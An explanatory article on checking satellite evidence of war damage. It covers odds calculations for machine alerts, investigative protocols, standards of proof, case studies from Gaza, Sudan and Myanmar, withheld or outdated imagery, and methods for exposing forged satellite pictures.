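A damage file that inspectors could score later, with its image dates, building outlines, threshold and version number, already holds much of what a comparison needs. Before anyone can compare two figures for the same war, both parties must also publish:

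- the area covered
- whether the building list includes sheds and other temporary structures
- the lightest damage they count, and whether they mark any building only because of what is next to it
- the source of their figures for homes, and any weights
- the origin of the data, so that readers can see when two figures come from the same count.

The building list matters most, because if UNOSAT and the radar researchers gave each building the same identification number, anyone could drop the "possibly damaged" class, stop both counts on the same day and see which buildings were still in dispute. An investigator could then look for photographs of a random sample of the roughly 46,000 building outlines that only radar flagged in September 2024, and find out how many were really damaged.

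## How is a single unexpected detection verified?

A count of damaged buildings can be roughly right even when many individual labels are wrong, because false alarms and misses partly cancel out. Errors can't cancel out in a single detection, such as a burned village or possible burial site that no other source has described. Before anyone checks it, the odds that it is real are usually poor.

### Why most alerts are false

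Suppose a program searches a million image tiles, 20 of which contain a burned village. It detects 90 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, about a twelfth of the pre-war false-positive rate that Scher and Van Den Hoek measured in Gaza. The program raises 18 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any one alert is correct is about 2 per cent.

An analyst then compares each alert with a sharper photograph. This check passes 90 per cent of the real alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones. The table shows the effect of this check and of further checks, assuming they have the same pass rates and their errors are unrelated.

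| Stage | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 18 | 1,000 | 2% |
| One check | 16.2 | 50 | 24% |
| Two checks | 14.6 | 2.5 | 85% |
| Three checks | 13.1 | 0.1 | 99% |

The general rule is simplest in odds, the number of real alerts for each false one:

odds after a check = odds before × (share of real alerts that pass / share of false alerts that pass)

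Each check passes 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones, so it multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. This multiplier depends mostly on how many false alerts pass. Passing every real alert would raise it only to 20, while letting through half as many false alerts would raise it to 36. Each check also rejects some real villages, and after three checks 13 of the 20 are left.

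The second check helps much less if it repeats the errors of the first. If a second analyst looks at the same photograph and makes the same mistake on four out of five false alerts, 40 false alerts remain, and the chance that a remaining alert is real rises to only 27 per cent.

The figure of 20 burned villages is an assumption, since nobody knows the number in advance. An alert that passed both independent checks would have a 37 per cent chance of being real if there were two burned villages and a 98 per cent chance if there were 200. An alert from a region at peace therefore needs more checking than the same alert from a region where villages are burning every week.

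Information from the ground can improve the starting odds. Suppose reports of fighting point to 10,000 of the million tiles, and these contain 15 of the 20 villages. The program then raises 13.5 real alerts and 10 false ones, and a single check brings the chance that an alert is real to 96 per cent. Scher told GIJN that scientists need journalists and aid workers to know "where to look, and what to look for, and when". But a report used to choose where the program searches cannot also count as confirmation of what it finds there, because the starting odds already include it. A search guided by reports also misses the five villages that nobody reported, where a machine search would be most useful.

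### From an alert to a finding

Human-rights investigators rarely calculate these odds, but their procedures deal with the same errors. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the main guide, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). It covers digital information that any member of the public can see, request or buy, including commercial satellite images. It describes a cycle of searching, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis, which investigators may repeat many times in one case. Investigators can apply its principles to a satellite alert in roughly the following order.

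Investigators first save the evidence. They keep the original file untouched, analyse a copy, log everyone who handles either, and calculate a hash so they can later show that nobody has altered the file. They should have at least three copies on two types of storage, with one stored elsewhere. OHCHR also expects them to record the names and versions of any automated tools, and the users or developers must be able to explain the software in court. For a machine detection, it makes sense to also save the program's threshold and the "before" image, because a retrained program may not flag the same tile again.

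Next, analysts establish where and when the damage happened. The image's coordinates give the place, but a pair of images shows only that something happened between two dates. If the images are 95 days apart, like some of UNOSAT's surveys of Gaza, almost any report of violence nearby will seem to match. In a district with one reported attack every 30 days on average, there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least one report will fall within a 95-day gap, even if the alert is false. With a one-day gap, the chance is about 3 per cent, so a matching report can be much stronger evidence when the images are closer together.

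Low-resolution images help verify a detection because satellites take them more often. Chaudhuri and Ramalho (2026) compared satellite images with survivors' testimony in *The 'Lost' Villages of Myanmar's Rakhine*, a Bellingcat investigation. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), they used low- and high-resolution images and signs such as smoke to identify 115 villages partly or wholly razed since the 2021 coup.

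Investigators should also write down every explanation that could produce the same image. OHCHR tells them to work with several hypotheses and to list known facts, assumptions and gaps separately. An investigation in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, shows why it isn't enough to confirm that something burned. XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, describes how the monitoring group Vigil followed up a fire alert from the village of Adi Chilo in 2021. Burnt-out vehicles, houses and food stocks first suggested a battle. But the houses had burned from the inside, no burn scars connected them, and the scattered pattern suggested that someone had gone from door to door. Vigil compared images from several dates with witness testimony, social media, accounts from local experts and press reports of killings on 10 February, and concluded that there had been two incidents.

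The next step is to look for sources that do not depend on the image or on each other. Ten accounts may have posted the same video, so OHCHR advises investigators to look for the original. It also advises them to describe what they find as the first copy found online, since someone may have shared the file earlier in a private chat. Investigators should also examine who the source is connected to and whether the source's other posts fit with being in that place. Precise claims are more useful than vague ones because investigators can test them against the image. For example, "they burned the houses north of the mosque on Tuesday" is much easier to disprove than "they burned everything." Investigators should take a witness's account before showing the image, or the witness may describe what is in the picture.

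A second person should then review the work. OHCHR recommends peer review and testing rival hypotheses to guard against bias. As when checking a random sample, the reviewer should work blind, on a set that includes places where nothing happened. If the reviewer marks 5 of 100 undisturbed villages as burned, the organisation has measured the 5 per cent false-positive rate used in the calculation above instead of guessing it.

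Finally, the investigators say how sure they are and what they don't know. OHCHR warns against overstating conclusions and using emotive language. Many satellite analysts write that an image is "consistent with" a burning or a burial. This means that the image looks as it should if the claim is true, but it doesn't indicate how often something else would look the same, which matters more. A better statement would also name the alternatives and include the analyst's reasons for rejecting them.

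### Standards of proof

Each body has its own standard of proof, the degree of certainty it requires before it states something as fact, so evidence that satisfies one body may not satisfy another. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), raises the standard as a case moves towards a conviction.

| Decision | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICC prosecutor opens an investigation | Reasonable basis to proceed |
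| ICC judges issue an arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| ICC judges send a case to trial | Substantial grounds to believe |
| ICC judges convict | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| UN inquiry publishes a finding | Usually reasonable grounds to believe or conclude |
| International Court of Justice (ICJ) upholds a charge of exceptional gravity against a state | Fully conclusive evidence |

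UN inquiries usually require about as much proof as an arrest warrant does. The 2018 fact-finding mission on Myanmar, which counted at least 392 destroyed villages, asked whether reliable first-hand information, consistent with other material, would lead an ordinarily prudent person to conclude that an event had happened. This standard is well below proof beyond reasonable doubt. Inquiries can accept it because they don't send anyone to prison, and because governments often keep them out of the country.

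Courts do not attach percentages to these standards, except that the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, means more likely than not. In the example, an alert that has passed two checks is 85 per cent likely to be correct, which would meet the civil standard but leave a reasonable doubt.

A pattern can meet a higher standard of proof than any single incident in it. In the example, about 17 alerts survive two checks, and each has an 85 per cent chance of being real. If their errors are unrelated, there is only about a 7 per cent chance that all 17 are real, but a more than 99 per cent chance that at least ten are. An inquiry could safely say that someone had burned at least ten villages in the region, but it could not safely name any one of them. This no longer holds if the errors are related, for example if dry-season farm fires cause all the false alerts.

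Each part of a claim must also meet the standard. After a missile hit the Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024, a satellite photograph showed the collapsed toxicology department, so the damage was not in dispute. Ukraine blamed a Russian cruise missile and Russia blamed Ukrainian air defences. The UN said there was a "high likelihood" of a direct hit by a missile that Russia had launched, according to a caption in News.at's *Forscher wollen Konflikte mit Satellitendaten analysieren* (2026). That qualifier applies to the weapon and who fired it, the disputed parts of the claim.

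### Large bomb craters in southern Gaza

A New York Times investigation published in December 2023 shows how much work it can take to check a machine's alerts. The newspaper's journalists programmed an AI tool to look for bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza, where Israel had told civilians to go. The tool flagged more than 1,600 possible craters. The journalists reviewed every one by hand and discarded shadows, water towers and craters from earlier conflicts. They measured the rest and kept the 208 that were about 40 feet (12 metres) or more across.

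The published figures do not show how many of the tool's alerts were false. About 1,400 candidates did not make the final list, but some were real craters that were too small to include. If the tool itself flagged the 208 craters on the list, at least 13 per cent of its alerts were real, and the share could be much higher.

The hand check was probably a strong one. In an image with 0.5-metre pixels, a 12-metre crater is about 24 pixels wide, so a person can easily tell it from a water tower. A crater from an earlier war looks much the same as a new one, so ruling out old craters requires an older image of the same field. But reviewing the alerts could not recover craters that the tool had missed, and bombs that hit buildings may leave rubble instead of a clean crater, so the 208 is best read as a minimum.

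The size of the bombs is inferred from the width of the craters. Munitions experts said that in Gaza's light, sandy soil, craters this wide generally come only from 2,000-pound bombs, according to Jordan News. A separate search by CNN and the AI company Synthetaic found more than 500 craters over 12 metres wide from the first month of the war. The two totals can both be right, since the Times counted only southern Gaza and over a longer period. The searches support each other on the existence of large craters, especially if somebody matches them crater by crater, but much less on the weight of the bombs, because both infer it from the width. If a smaller bomb with a delayed fuse could dig a 12-metre hole in sand, both would be wrong about the weight. Bomb fragments photographed at a few of the craters would be a better test.

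The Israeli military did not dispute the count. The Daily Beast reported that a military spokesperson told the Times that "questions of this kind will be looked into at a later stage". The craters show that large bombs fell in areas that Israel had told civilians to move to, but not what the pilots were aiming at or how many people died.

### Objects on the ground in El Fasher

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured El Fasher in Darfur on 26 October 2025 after a siege of nearly 18 months. Independent investigators could not get in. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab studied satellite images and found what it believed were bodies.

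A body is close to the limit of what a satellite can show. Nathaniel Raymond of the lab told ABC News (2025) that the objects measured 1.3 to 2 metres and appeared within 72 hours of the takeover. At a resolution of 0.3 metres, about the sharpest that companies sell, an object of that size is four to seven pixels long and one or two wide, so no analyst can recognise a person from its shape alone.

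The lab therefore compared images over time and looked at what surrounded the objects. It published its first report on 27 October. The objects and patches of reddish ground in that day's images were absent from earlier ones, according to Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). By December the lab had identified at least 150 "clusters of objects consistent with human remains" in and around the city, JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) reports. CounterVortex's *Sudan* lists the criteria as the objects' size, when they appeared, and how close they were to discoloured ground.

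The strongest part of the image evidence comes from the lab's monitoring of the clusters over a month. Middle East Eye reports that 108 of them changed in size between the first images and 28 November. The main rival explanation was that the clusters were debris. Radio Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* reports the lab's argument that the clusters, unlike debris, disappeared, burned or ended up under freshly turned earth. Vehicles of a kind the RSF uses stood near at least 31 of the clusters.

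This is a good test because the two explanations predict different later images, which the lab could check. Luggage that fleeing families dropped could also vanish if people came back for it or looted it, but that would not explain the reddish ground or the digging. The test is less informative about the 42 or so clusters that did not change, since some may be bodies that nobody moved and others may be debris.

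Other kinds of evidence support the lab's main conclusion. Witnesses described fighters going from house to house, separating men from women and children, and shooting the men. RSF fighters also posted videos, and Arab News' *New satellite images suggest ‘mass graves’ in Sudan’s El-Fasher* reports that the satellite images match both the videos and the witness accounts. Neither the accounts nor the videos depend on the satellite, and the fighters had little reason to invent evidence against themselves. Together, this evidence makes it very hard to doubt that RSF fighters killed many people in El Fasher. It does not confirm each of the 150 clusters, since a video filmed in one street provides little evidence about a cluster across the city.

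The images can't show how many people died, because nobody can count the bodies in a cluster a few pixels wide. They also can't show who the dead were or whether they were fighting. The lab found two areas of disturbed earth "consistent with mass graves", at a mosque and a former children's hospital, but confirming what is in them would require digging. The lab called for urgent international access to the city.

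Images alone could not establish some of the lab's claims. Its first report, which also used open-source data, said that the RSF's actions might amount to a "systematic and intentional process of ethnic cleansing". Showing intent requires other evidence, such as orders, statements or a pattern in who was spared. According to Middle East Eye (2025), the lab's third report took the lack of visible large-scale movement out of the city as a sign that most civilians were trapped or dead.

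Satellite images that show nobody leaving are weak evidence that nobody left, unless they would probably have shown people leaving. If a group sets out at a random time and walks for three hours along roads that a satellite photographs once a day, the picture has a one in eight chance of showing it. People who walk at night or in twos and threes would hardly ever show up. Counts of arrivals in the surrounding towns are a much better check.

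The press also made the findings sound firmer than the lab had. Radio Dabanga's *New Yale HRL satellite evidence* kept the lab's hedge that the activity was consistent with "possible burnings and burials", but said an earlier report had confirmed large-scale executions. Radio Dabanga's December headline said the lab had confirmed mass killings and a cover-up. The conclusion about the killings is very probably right, but it took the images, witnesses and videos together to confirm it.

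### When no second source exists

Many detections will never have a witness or a video. The residents may be dead or scattered, and the phone network may be down. In those cases, a lack of reports is only weak evidence that the detection is false.

Where journalists hear of few attacks, the lack of a news report only slightly lowers the chance that an alert is real. Suppose journalists hear of 30 per cent of the village burnings in a district. A real burning then goes unreported 70 per cent of the time and a false alert always goes unreported, so by the odds rule the lack of a report multiplies the odds that the alert is real by 0.7. An alert with a 24 per cent chance of being real drops only to 18 per cent. If journalists heard of 95 per cent of burnings, the lack of a report would cut the chance to under 2 per cent. An investigator therefore has to ask how likely a report from that place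 would have been before treating the lack of one as a reason for doubt.

A study by researchers at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, published in *Nature* in September 2026, proposes three ways of using satellite data in research on armed conflict and compares them with existing methods in two conflicts, according to the journal's summary. The researchers argue that media reports concentrate on deaths and cover some places far better than others, so destroyed homes and crops often go unrecorded. Satellites record physical damage whether or not a reporter is nearby, but they miss some kinds of harm and don't explain what happened. The researchers therefore combine satellite data with media reports.

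During the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar in 2017, death counts suggested that violence fell quickly after a week, but satellite data showed that the destruction of villages went on for months, as News.at reports. Both records can be correct, because soldiers can burn an empty village without killing anyone. An investigator who required a report of deaths before accepting a detection would have rejected real burnings from those later months.

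The second case combined data on destroyed buildings in Ukraine with data on who controlled the territory. Russian forces destroyed significantly more buildings when they captured ground than Ukrainian forces did when they retook it. The study doesn't by itself explain this pattern, since the battles may have differed in length or in how hard the defenders fought, and it doesn't show who destroyed a particular house. It also doesn't offer a way to verify a single alert, but it does show that a second source may have no record of the damage because it records something else.

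Without a second source, investigators can still test a detection by looking for the consequences they would expect, as the Yale lab did with debris. They can write down what they would expect to see under each explanation, then wait for more images. If farmers burned a field, crops should return next season. If someone burned a village and drove out its people, the roofs should stay missing and the paths should grow over. Another type of sensor can help rule out a fault in the image, but it can't show who lit the fire.

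In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a victim state may rely more freely on inference when it cannot collect direct proof in territory under another state's exclusive control. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. An analyst working from a satellite detection can apply a similar standard by making a narrower claim. For example, it may be safe to publish that about 40 buildings burned between 3 and 9 May, but not that soldiers burned the village.

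### Publishing too early or too late

*Near–Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning and Satellite Imagery* (2025) describes a system that detects conflict fires in Sudan within about 24 to 30 hours. Tracing a video or finding a witness usually takes longer, so somebody has to decide what to do with a detection before it can be verified.

Publishing a false alert can send aid workers down a dangerous road for nothing or make families believe that relatives are dead. It also gives an army an easy way to dismiss later, accurate reports. A true alert can do harm too, if it shows where survivors are hiding. The investigative project Myanmar Witness found people camped along roadsides in Demoso township but withheld the images for security reasons, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *How four years of war reduced Myanmar cities and towns to rubble*.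 Air strikes had reportedly hit displaced people's camps there, including a March 2025 strike that allegedly killed five civilians.

Delay can lead to deaths that a warning might have prevented, and it also lets evidence disappear. Most of the clusters in El Fasher changed within a month. In Hoyyar Siri, a village in Rakhine, plants had grown back over the burned areas by September 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Three new structures had also appeared, probably part of a checkpoint of the Arakan Army, an armed group fighting Myanmar's junta. An investigator who had only an image from that month would see a green field with three structures. Former residents, who could not return, said the structures included sheds for stolen cattle, a use that no satellite image could have shown.

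The right moment depends on what the organisation means to do with the alert. If acting on a true alert does an amount of good B, and acting on a false one does an amount of harm C, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real is above

C / (B + C)

If a false accusation against an army does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold for accusing is 80 per cent, and the alert in the example needs two checks to reach it. Ordering a new photograph costs little. If a wasted order does a twentieth as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold for ordering is about 5 per cent, which the alert reaches after one check but not at its initial 2 per cent. These ratios are judgements, but writing them down keeps an organisation from using one threshold for every decision.

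An organisation can act in stages. Within hours, it can order new images and save the old ones. Once the first check succeeds, it can privately warn people who could help. After a second, independent check, it can publicly name the place and event. If it publishes before the checks are complete, for instance because an attack on the next village seems likely, it should say which checks are missing and later add the result to the same page, even if the alert turns out to be a farmer's fire.

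## Can the image itself be trusted?

An analyst who labels a satellite picture carefully can still publish a false claim if the picture is old or forged, or if the provider withheld a more telling one. All three problems affected reporting on the Middle East in 2026.

### Old pictures that people share as new

In late September 2026, satellite pictures of a flattened Rafah, in southern Gaza, spread across social media and the press. Some reports presented them as new, including The National's *New Google Earth satellite images show extensive Gaza destruction* (2026). In the Bellingcat article *Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins*, Godin (2026) traced the Rafah picture to the European company Airbus, whose satellite took it on 25 February. Google told him that the picture had been on its maps since June, and some users had discussed what seem to be the same images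 in May. A few newspapers got the date right, including El País, where Álvarez and Navarro (2026) wrote in *Gaza before and after* that the photographs came from February.

The pictures showed real destruction, but by September they understated it. Godin compared them with Planet Labs images from that month and found that buildings near Rafah's stadium and several schools that were standing in February had since gone. UNOSAT's count of destroyed structures in Gaza rose by about 11,000 between 11 October 2025 and 16 June 2026, about 44 a day. If demolition continued at that pace, a reader who took the February picture for a September one would have missed about 9,500 destroyed structures across the Strip.

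Three dates are easy to confuse: the day the satellite took the image, the day a map service added it, and the day somebody shared it. Only the first is when the ground looked as shown. The gap between that date and the others can be much longer than seven months. Untold Mag pointed out that in May 2025 Google's map still showed Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City intact, though it was by then in ruins.

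Online maps also have no single capture date, because they are mosaics that software assembles from images taken on different days, usually choosing pieces without cloud. A post from May 2026 that Godin quotes describes new images of central and southern Gaza only. Somebody who scrolled from Rafah to Jabaliya in the north would probably have passed from a 2026 image to an older one, with nothing on the map to mark the change. Anyone counting ruins across such a boundary would be adding up damage from two different dates.

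Google Earth's "Historical Imagery" feature shows dated images of a place, but some of the dates are ranges. In Lead Stories' *FAKE 'After Image' Does NOT Match Actual Destruction* (2026), two pictures of a mosque on Gaza City's coast are labeled "older-10/19/2023" and "older-4/3/2024". It is safest to assume that each picture may include pieces taken earlier than the date shown. A building that stands in the second picture may therefore have been gone by 3 April 2024, but one that is rubble there had been destroyed by then.

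### Pictures that providers withhold

Commercial providers limited the supply of Gaza images during the first year of the war, according to Scher and Van Den Hoek, whose radar maps went to newsrooms and aid organisations while sharp photographs were scarce.

The restrictions of 2026 went further. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Planet Labs began delaying its images. AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) reported a delay of 96 hours for the Gulf states on 6 March. Days later the company extended the delay to 14 days and widened it to include Iran, nearby allied bases and "existing conflict zones", SpaceWar reported. On 4 April it stopped releasing images of Iran and the wider region indefinitely, at the request of the US government, according to ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. Two other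 providers, Vantor and Satellogic, had already set similar limits.

These measures were meant to keep Iran from using the images to target US troops, but they also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to a New York Times article by Ballinger, who developed the Pixel-Wise T-Test, and the journalist Zach Toombs. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises the article. They wrote that access remained restricted for much of the year, although Planet had partly restored it by November. Vantor said it was following its own policies, but these companies' largest customer is the US government. Kevin O'Connell, a former US commercial space official, doubted that the limits worked, since Chinese and other competitors soon offered pictures of the same places. If he is right, the restrictions mostly affected journalists and aid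 groups.

Delays make a damage map out of date, and the error is largest when the bombing is heaviest. Scher and Van Den Hoek's program detected about 2,300 newly damaged buildings a day in the first six weeks of the Gaza war. At that rate, a map made from images 96 hours old would miss about 9,000 damaged buildings, and one made from images 14 days old would miss about 32,000.

Withholding images of whole areas causes a different error, because governments ask for restrictions where armies are fighting. Suppose a city has 100,000 buildings and a provider releases images covering 80,000 of them, of which 16,000 are damaged. A mapmaker who treats the other 20,000 as undamaged reports 16 per cent damage, while one who assumes they resemble the visible part reports 20 per cent. If the hidden districts had the worst fighting and half their buildings are damaged, the true figure is 26 per cent.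 Based on the images alone, the figure could be anywhere from 16 to 36 per cent, and a mapmaker can show this uncertainty by marking the hidden buildings "not seen".

Missing images can become available later if a provider withheld them, but not if no satellite took them. In July Planet restored access to images of almost 800 places in Iran. The BBC then examined images of Isfahan and Bushehr taken since 9 March and found damaged or destroyed buildings, sunken ships, and craters in runways. Iran had already repaired some of the craters, so an inspector who arrived in July would not have found them all.

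### What free satellites can replace

Free radar data from Sentinel-1 can fill part of the gap. An organisation with a small budget can use them to choose which neighbourhoods to photograph in high resolution, but they cannot replace the photographs. Their 40-metre pixels are too coarse to show which of several adjoining houses fell, or whether a house collapsed or lost a wall. The gap also makes radar maps harder to check, because researchers score them against UNOSAT's labels, which come from the same commercial photographs.

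Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are also free, take ordinary photographs with 10-metre pixels. A 60-by-60-metre hangar covers 36 pixels, while a 10-by-10-metre house covers one. Sentinel-2 images can therefore confirm that a hangar burned down but will seldom settle a dispute about a single house.

Free data can face restrictions too. Bellingcat reported an apparent 24-hour delay over Gaza, and the Council of the EU formally ordered one for part of the Gulf of Oman, covering both Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2. Geoawesome reports that the US requested the Gulf of Oman delay on 26 May 2026 and that it has no end date. A one-day delay matters little for counting buildings, but it could seriously hinder efforts to warn the next village.

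### What one image costs

In southern Lebanon, displaced people buy satellite images to find out whether their homes are still standing. A single sharp image costs 200 to 500 US dollars, according to residents quoted in Xinhua's *Satellite imagery offers an expensive window into war damage in S. Lebanon* (2026). One woman paid 300 dollars and learned that her three-storey house in Khiam was a pile of stones. A before-and-after pair costs twice as much, and the images go out of date when more buildings are demolished.

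Organisations can spread the cost because one image covers many homes. Ballinger quoted $13.9 million for new images of all Ukraine, or about $23 per square kilometre. At that rate, one set of images of the whole Gaza Strip would cost about $8,400, and a new set every week for a year would cost about $440,000. A $300 image would cover about 13 square kilometres, so neighbours who order separately may each be paying for the same picture.

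### Two forgeries and how fact-checkers exposed them

Missing images also help forgers, because fewer genuine pictures can contradict them. At the start of the Iran war, the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted a "before and after" pair that it said showed the destruction of a US radar in Qatar. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) found that the site was a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image of 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reported for AFP that the cars were in the same places in the "after" picture. They are very unlikely to have stayed there for a year and through an air strike.

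Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, noticed structures at the top and bottom of the "after" picture that were missing from the "before" one. He also ran the "after" picture through Google's detector for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add. The detector reported that Google AI had made all or part of the picture.

Exposing a fake picture does not show that nothing happened. Iran had hit the Bahrain base, and genuine images showed damage there that differed in detail from the forged damage. The Gaza picture that Lead Stories debunked was a fake "after" view of a neighbourhood that really was in ruins.

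In the other forgery, an account on X posed as MizarVision, a satellite-intelligence company in Shanghai, and posted a black-and-white picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex on fire. DW found that the smoke plumes were nearly identical, all at the same stage of the explosion, and that the oil tanks beneath them matched real ones on Google Earth. MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and had warned in February that accounts in its name on X were impostors.

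People can fake images of damage without AI. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, recounts how the analyst Damien Symon checked a picture of supposed damage at India's Adampur airbase in May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan. He compared it with recent images and showed that someone had doctored it. Editing can also hide what is on the ground. Strick describes a Russian military site hidden under copied squares of forest on Yandex's maps, though other providers' images showed the buildings. Someone could hide a ruined street in the same way by pasting intact roofs over it.

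AI has made forgery much quicker, though. On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that generated a satellite-style picture of any place from a typed request. Within hours researchers had used it to make fake images of bomb craters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Google withdrew the tool the next day and said it would work on stronger safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

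### Checking a picture, step by step

**Getting the original from the provider.** A screenshot has usually lost the information needed to check an image: the satellite, the time to the second, the coordinates, the viewing angle and the sun's position. The provider has all of this and can say whether the picture is its own. When pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger appeared online, Vantor's satellite image helped confirm that they were fake, Chopra reports. Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026) advises suspicion of any high-resolution picture that names no provider.

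Satellites follow predictable orbits, and free websites calculate where each one was at a given time. If the satellite named in a caption was on the other side of the Earth at the stated time, the caption is wrong. If it was overhead, the image could still be fake, because a forger can look up real passes too. A searchable catalogue from the satellite's provider is better evidence, because it lists the images the satellite actually took.

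**Compare the shadows with the sun.** The length of a shadow on flat ground depends on the height of the building and of the sun:

shadow length = building height / tan(sun's elevation)

At 10:30 solar time, a common hour for imaging satellites, a 45-metre tower in Gaza casts a 47-metre shadow on 25 February, when the sun is about 44 degrees above the horizon, and a 37-metre shadow on 28 September, when it is at about 50 degrees. The difference is more than 30 pixels in a sharp image, so measuring a shadow could have shown that the viral pictures of Gaza did not come from late September. That would not have been enough to date them, because the sun returns to its February height in mid-October.

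Shadows can also reveal an edited picture. The Bahrain forgery was made from a February photograph. Shadows there are about a fifth shorter at the same hour in early March, so any that the AI left unchanged were too long for March. Shadows within one picture should also all point the same way, but those of added rubble or smoke often don't.

A satellite image can be checked against one from a second satellite. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post did this when US companies were withholding their images. Its journalists found 128 satellite pictures published by Iranian state-linked media and compared 109 of them with Sentinel-2 images. They then counted at least 228 damaged structures and items of equipment at 15 American bases and other military sites. The second source mattered because Iran had an obvious interest in exaggerating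 the damage. The check works best on large objects. Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 metres wide, so a match does not rule out small additions to a genuine picture.

An investigator should calculate and record an image file's hash as soon as the file arrives. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It is not evidence that the file was genuine to begin with, since a forged picture has a hash too. A compressed copy from social media will have a different hash from the original even if both look the same.

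Somebody without money or contacts can do more of this than one might expect.

| Check | Free version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original from the provider | Look for a named provider and see whether it published the picture itself | Buying the file costs money, and the provider may be withholding it |
| Satellite pass | Orbit-tracking websites | Useless if the caption names no satellite or time |
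| Shadows | A sun-position calculator and a building of known height | Two dates a year give the same sun |
| Second satellite | Sentinel-2 images | Single houses are too small |
| Older images of the site | Google Earth's history, or Wayback, the archive of the mapping company Esri | The archive may have nothing recent |
| AI watermark | Google's SynthID detector | Finds only Google's watermark |
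| Hash | Free software on any computer | Cannot show that the file was genuine |

A detector for Google's SynthID watermark is worth trying, but only a positive result is very informative, because fakes made with other companies' generators or ordinary editing software don't carry the mark. Programs that judge a picture by its appearance are less reliable still. One put the chance that a fake picture of Gulf oil fires was AI-made at 73 per cent, even though Gemini's visible watermark was in the corner.

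With only ten minutes, the best place to start is older images of the site. *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar* (Thompson, 2026) exposed a second fake of the same radar by comparing it with real satellite images, in which the installation looks quite different. Older images also reveal the photograph that a forger started from, as they did for Bahrain. They will not expose a fake made from a recent commercial image that the public has never seen, so in that case somebody has to ask the provider.
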